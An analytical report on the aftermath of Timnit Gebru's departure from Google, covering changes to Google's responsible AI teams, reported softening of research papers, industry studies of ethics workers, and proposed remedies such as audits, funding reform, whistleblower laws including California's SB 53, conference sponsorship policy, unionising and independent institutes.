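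In February 2025 Fiona Cicconi, the chief people officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told staff that "in the future we will no longer have aspirational goals". She said Google, as a federal contractor, was reviewing its programmes in light of recent court decisions and President Trump's executive orders. Alphabet also removed from its annual report a line, present since 2021, about making diversity "part of everything we do". A spokesperson had no updated figures for Pichai's target. Cicconi did not say whether Google still evaluated vice presidents on diversity, and it is unclear what they would now have to achieve. Gebru had correctly expected a backlash, but it came from the federal government and conservative groups threatening to sue rather than from the groups she had named.

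It is less clear what became of the rules for reviewing papers. Hanna, who left Google in February 2022, told Tech Brew that the approval process was still "really arduous" and that the outcome depended heavily on which reviewer a paper got. She had left to join Gebru's new research institute, so she was not a neutral witness. But Google had the chance to contradict her and, a year after the deadline its executives had set themselves, declined to say whether it had changed the process at all.

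In May 2021, Croak announced that Google would also double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase the budget, but Tech Brew could not get a timeline or funding details (*What on earth are they doing?*, 2021). A year later, Google still gave no numbers. Croak said that the teams were growing, while Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". A spokesperson had told Bloomberg in 2021 that "hundreds of people" worked on responsible AI, but that figure doesn't show whether the research staff doubled, because it could include people outside Croak's organisation.

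In April 2024 Pichai split up Google's responsible AI work again. The teams in Google Research moved to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and other teams had recently joined the Trust and Safety department. The move could give the researchers more influence over new models or make them more dependent on the people whose models they examine. Pichai's tone with employees had also changed since December 2020. In the memo announcing the move, he told them that Google "is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

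Google also changed the team's stated purpose. In March 2025 the watchdog The Midas Project noticed that Google had removed references to diversity and equity from the team's web page. The new text also replaced "marginalised communities" and "underrepresented groups" with more neutral terms, according to Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus*. Harm to marginalised people had been a central subject of the Ethical AI team's research and of the Stochastic Parrots paper.

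A month earlier, Google had revised its AI Principles and dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Fortune, 2025). It had published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, so the pledge was not a response to Gebru's exit. But in 2021 a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was expanding its responsible AI work "in keeping with our AI principles". The revision therefore also loosened the standard that Google had invoked for the group.

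It is unclear whether Croak still leads any of this work. Google's undated profile, *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*, gives her the title she held after the reorganisation, while NCWIT's *Marian Rogers Croak*, also undated, calls her vice president of "Human Centered AI and Foundational ML". Dean has left. In August 2026 Pichai announced that Dean was starting an independent company with the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat, with Google as a founding investor, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over running Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the responsible AI teams in their messages to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

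## What did the reporting show about company ethics teams, and which remedies followed?

The Ethical AI team had warned Google's managers about reorganisations two months before the company moved it under Marian Croak. In a private letter that Johnson obtained and described in VentureBeat, team members wrote that companies sometimes use reorganisation to shunt employees "who've engaged in advocacy and organizing into new roles". They asked Google to reinstate Gebru, keep Bengio as their manager and clarify its rules on sensitive research by the end of March 2021. They also wanted a public guarantee of research integrity covering even subjects close to the company's business, such as large language models.

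Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported further demands from a letter, possibly the same one, that Hanna sent on 16 December. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru a higher position than before, remove Kacholia from the team's reporting line and train managers in racial literacy, and wanted Kacholia and Dean to apologise to Gebru. Google removed Kacholia from the reporting line and started to revise its review rules, but it took the team away from Bengio and did not bring Gebru back.

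### Papers, fear and money

The best evidence that Google interfered with research came from Reuters, whose findings Johnson relayed. Reuters found that Google had asked authors to soften at least three AI papers, according to the account in Insurance Journal. One was about content recommendation systems like YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and produce discriminatory results. The published version made nearly the opposite claim, that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

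In the second paper, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third was Carlini's paper on language models that leak their training data. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Carlini called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". According to BusinessLIVE, he wrote that the lawyers had made the authors delete their finding that models leaked copyrighted material.

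Reuters had seen or heard drafts and internal correspondence, so these cases do not depend on Gebru's account, but there are only a few of them. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, and all three of the softened papers were published. That count leaves out papers that researchers decided not to write. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

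Johnson's own evidence about life inside Google is more limited. For his March article, he spoke to two unnamed people familiar with the company's ethics and policy work. One described a "deep sense of fear." She said that after Gebru's exit, employees from underrepresented groups worried that if they pushed too hard, colleagues would file complaints to get them out. This is one person's impression, and Johnson gave no example of such a complaint.

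He also quoted a source who thought it sensible to put Google's scattered fairness projects under one leader but worried about whether Google would pay for the work, asking, "where's the money at?" The source wanted jobs for people to test fairness inside products, and said the existing teams were "really, really small in comparison to the products". The claim about team size is easier to believe because the source did not object to the reorganisation, and because even Croak's whole group made up only about 3% of the staff under Dean.

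In a VentureBeat newsletter, Johnson compared Google with Facebook, drawing on Karen Hao's investigation for MIT Technology Review. Hao had reported that Facebook's responsible AI team worked on algorithmic bias instead of misinformation and polarisation after conservative politicians complained about the company. One researcher told Hao about an order to block an algorithm for detecting medical misinformation that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, called the story's core narrative incorrect but didn't dispute particular facts. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, alleged factual errors, but Hao and her editor checked and found none.

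Johnson treated Google and Facebook as examples of the same problem, though they controlled their researchers differently. Google objected to a finished paper, so there was a draft that someone could leak. According to Hao, Facebook mostly decided beforehand which questions its team would work on, which outsiders are much less likely to notice.

### Ethics workers at other companies

A few sources at two companies cannot show what is normal in the industry. For a wider study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. One of the four coauthors worked at Google Research.

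The interviewees mostly described neglect. Engineers and product managers tended to be friendly and said they wanted to help, but they had launch dates to meet and often consulted the ethics team only after training a model. Companies judged staff by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and had no comparable measure for fairness. When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring how a model performed for different groups, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and there was no agreed answer. Frequent reorganisations, which left one intern with three bosses in three months, also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on to get anything done.

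Ali's team also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

This supports Johnson's picture of small teams that depend on others' goodwill, but it makes the Google affair look unusually dramatic. Part of the reason may be that Gebru's group published research, while many of the interviewees advised product teams. A manager can ignore advice without anyone outside the company hearing of it, which is harder to do with a paper that has a deadline and outside coauthors.

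The study's interviews come closer to Johnson's on the risk to individuals. A man the study calls Dave started the AI ethics work at his company, then left because he expected to become the whistleblower if a product went wrong, and "there were really no protections in place for me". Many participants named Gebru as proof of the danger, so their fear comes partly from her case and can't independently confirm it. Another weakness is that many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted refused to take part, some because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice.

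The study also quotes a 2019 VentureBeat article by Johnson, which defines "ethics washing" or "ethics theater" as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". Ali and colleagues thought this charge was too simple, because some ethics workers did change products by persuading people. A minority of interviewees described mandatory impact assessments, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval.

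### The remedies Johnson collected

The people Johnson interviewed for his VentureBeat policy analysis of 16 December 2020 had mostly given up on persuading companies. Chowdhury said it would now be hard to believe that an ethics team at a large technology company was more than ethics washing. Christina Colclough, the director of a consultancy called the Why Not Lab, said companies took part in ethics research to avoid regulation, and that governments had let them because it "got them off the hook". Everyone Johnson interviewed thought Google had been wrong, so the article is a poor guide to whether the company had a case. It is more useful on remedies, about which the interviewees disagreed.

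Colclough wanted independent auditors to check algorithms for legal compliance and risks to human rights. Chowdhury's company sold audits, so she had a commercial interest in the idea. Audits also have a practical weakness, since 80% of algorithm auditors in a survey cited by Ali and colleagues said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. Nor would an audit have helped Gebru publish her paper, because auditors examine a particular system and the paper was about a whole class of them.

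The sharpest disagreement was over whether to accept corporate money. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist about to join Berkeley, refused research funding from Google. She accepted that one researcher might stay independent of a funder, but thought that if many took money from the same company, the field would drift towards that company's interests. Jasmine McNealy, a lawyer and associate professor at the University of Florida, had recently accepted Google's money for AI ethics research and doubted that public universities could afford to refuse it. Colclough proposed taxing technology companies and giving the proceeds to universities through a general fund, so that the companies would have no say in the conclusions. McNealy and Abdurahman also supported higher taxes.

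Abdurahman, who ran a public technology project called We Be Imagining at Columbia University, wanted AI researchers to disclose their financial ties, as pharmaceutical researchers do. She opposed a proposal to make AI ethics a separate field modeled on bioethics, because it would divide "those who create and those who say what you created was bad". She also disliked the image of a lone researcher against a giant company, and wanted a movement that included Uber drivers, warehouse workers and content moderators as well as engineers.

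### Whistleblower protection

Days before her exit, Gebru herself asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower-style protection for AI ethics researchers. Katyal, the Berkeley law professor, gave Johnson the fullest argument for it. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's algorithms, because the company can claim them as trade secrets. If an algorithm discriminates, the people it harms may never find out why, and the employees who know may be afraid to tell them. Katyal feared that companies would hire the most talented researchers and then leave them "effectively muzzled from speaking". She called existing law "totally insufficient". The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers some protection against trade-secret claims, but Katyal thought it a small tool.

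Chowdhury supported more protection for whistleblowers but saw whistleblowing as a last resort. She feared that conservatives or white supremacists would dismiss people who went public as "SJW lefties trying to get a dunk" ("SJW" stands for "social justice warrior", an insult), and wanted companies to first create ways for employees to dissent internally. Google already had a channel for complaints about its models, though it would not tell Johnson which models had drawn the most complaints. Gebru's case raises doubts about Chowdhury's proposal, since Gebru had argued internally, at length and in writing, before she lost her job.

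Abdurahman asked which workers a new law would protect and called the line of inquiry "more defensive than what is required at this moment". Ozoma, the former Pinterest employee, was planning a fund for whistleblowers' medical needs, because Americans who lose their jobs may also lose their health insurance.

On 8 March 2021 Google Walkout for Real Change took the argument to state and national lawmakers. The Dissenter reported that in its letter, which cited Johnson's analysis, the group called the existing legal infrastructure "wholly insufficient", which was close to Katyal's wording. Johnson wrote that this was the second such appeal to Congress in two weeks, after one from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The two appeals had less in common than Johnson suggested, since according to his own newsletter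 that week, the commission was concerned with people inside government agencies essential to national security, not company researchers.

Trillium, an investment firm that owned Alphabet shares, later asked the company for stronger whistleblower protections. Whistleblower Network News reported that the request came after the employees' letter but did not say that the letter prompted it.

### Would the law now cover a dispute like Gebru's?

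California's general whistleblower law already applied in 2020. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. Gebru's paper surveyed the risks of language models and didn't report a breach of the law. Her complaints about discrimination fit the law better, but she would have had to show that they contributed to Google's decision, and an email to a list of colleagues is not obviously a report to someone in authority.

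SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, is the state's main law on the most powerful AI systems. It protects some employees who report dangers even if nobody has broken the law. Gebru's paper would have failed nearly every condition:

- The employee must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", in the words of Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.
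- The danger must involve a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The AI model must help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.
- The developer must have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. GPT-3, one of the models the paper discussed, took about a three-hundredth of that.

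The list does not include bias, carbon emissions or undocumented data, however serious the harm. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of the bill also covered contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed it to employees and dropped a reference to outside auditors. LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty for retaliation "meagre" for companies of this size, although an employee can also sue for damages.

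SB 53 would help a researcher in one situation like Gebru's. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a company suppressed a paper that contradicted its public statements on such a risk, any employee could report the false statement to the state's Attorney General. But Gebru wanted to publish, and the law would not give a researcher the right to do that. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who take information to the authorities.

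Other laws have similar gaps. Later in 2021, California passed the Silenced No More Act, which Ozoma helped draft. It lets employees speak about discrimination despite a nondisclosure agreement, but it does not protect research. The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025, covered substantial and specific dangers to public safety or health, with no minimum number of deaths. A researcher could argue that a biased medical system met that standard, but it would be harder to argue that the concerns raised in a literature review did.

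MIT Sloan reports that Gebru later recommended anti-discrimination laws alongside whistleblower protection. Anti-discrimination laws may have been more useful in her own case.

### Boycotts, a union and an institute

Some reviewers refused to assess Google's papers, but it is hard to boycott one company at conferences with anonymous review, where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. Johnson named no reviewer who had turned down a particular paper, and no source links the refusals to any change at Google.

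FAccT responded more concretely by suspending Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, one of the sponsorship chairs, told Johnson that the money "would not be in the best interests of the community". The employees' letter, which asked conferences to decline such sponsorship, cannot have caused the decision because it came six days after Ekstrand confirmed it. DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned, remained a sponsor.

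In 2022 the FAccT conference's steering committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, found that DeepMind gave $75,000 that year, about a fifth of all sponsorship, and that companies supplied 71% of the total. Sponsors covered nearly half the conference's costs, including travel grants for people who could not otherwise attend. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee was rejecting only companies with recent bad publicity while accepting others much like them. They recommended limiting any one sponsor's share and stating that accepting money was not an endorsement. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, and the review describes him as "conflicted".

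FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now includes that statement, and two objections from steering committee members can force a vote on a sponsor. But by 2025 the sponsors included Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025). Google had moved its responsible AI researchers into DeepMind the year before, so excluding Google no longer meant much.

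VentureBeat reported that the Alphabet Workers Union named Gebru's dismissal among its reasons for forming in January 2021. San Jose Inside's *We Are Responsible for the Technology We Bring into the World* (2021) reprinted a statement in which the union's founders promised to work for employees' freedom from "abuse, retaliation or discrimination". Gebru had told a conference panel that "some sort of union has to happen". A union might have helped her staff more than her, because she was a manager and American labour law generally does not protect supervisors who organise.

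Gebru's own remedy was to leave corporate research and found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In February 2022, two members of her old team, Hanna and Baker, resigned from Google to join her, and they published their farewell letters in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). Gebru told MIT Sloan that researchers at an independent institute can show "fundamental flaws in whatever technology that a company might be using". DAIR began with money from foundations, but Barocas and Hildebrandt do not regard foundations as fully independent either, since many are funded by industry fortunes and invest in the same technology companies. DAIR's researchers also gave up the Ethical AI team's chance to examine Google's systems from the inside and talk to the engineers building them.
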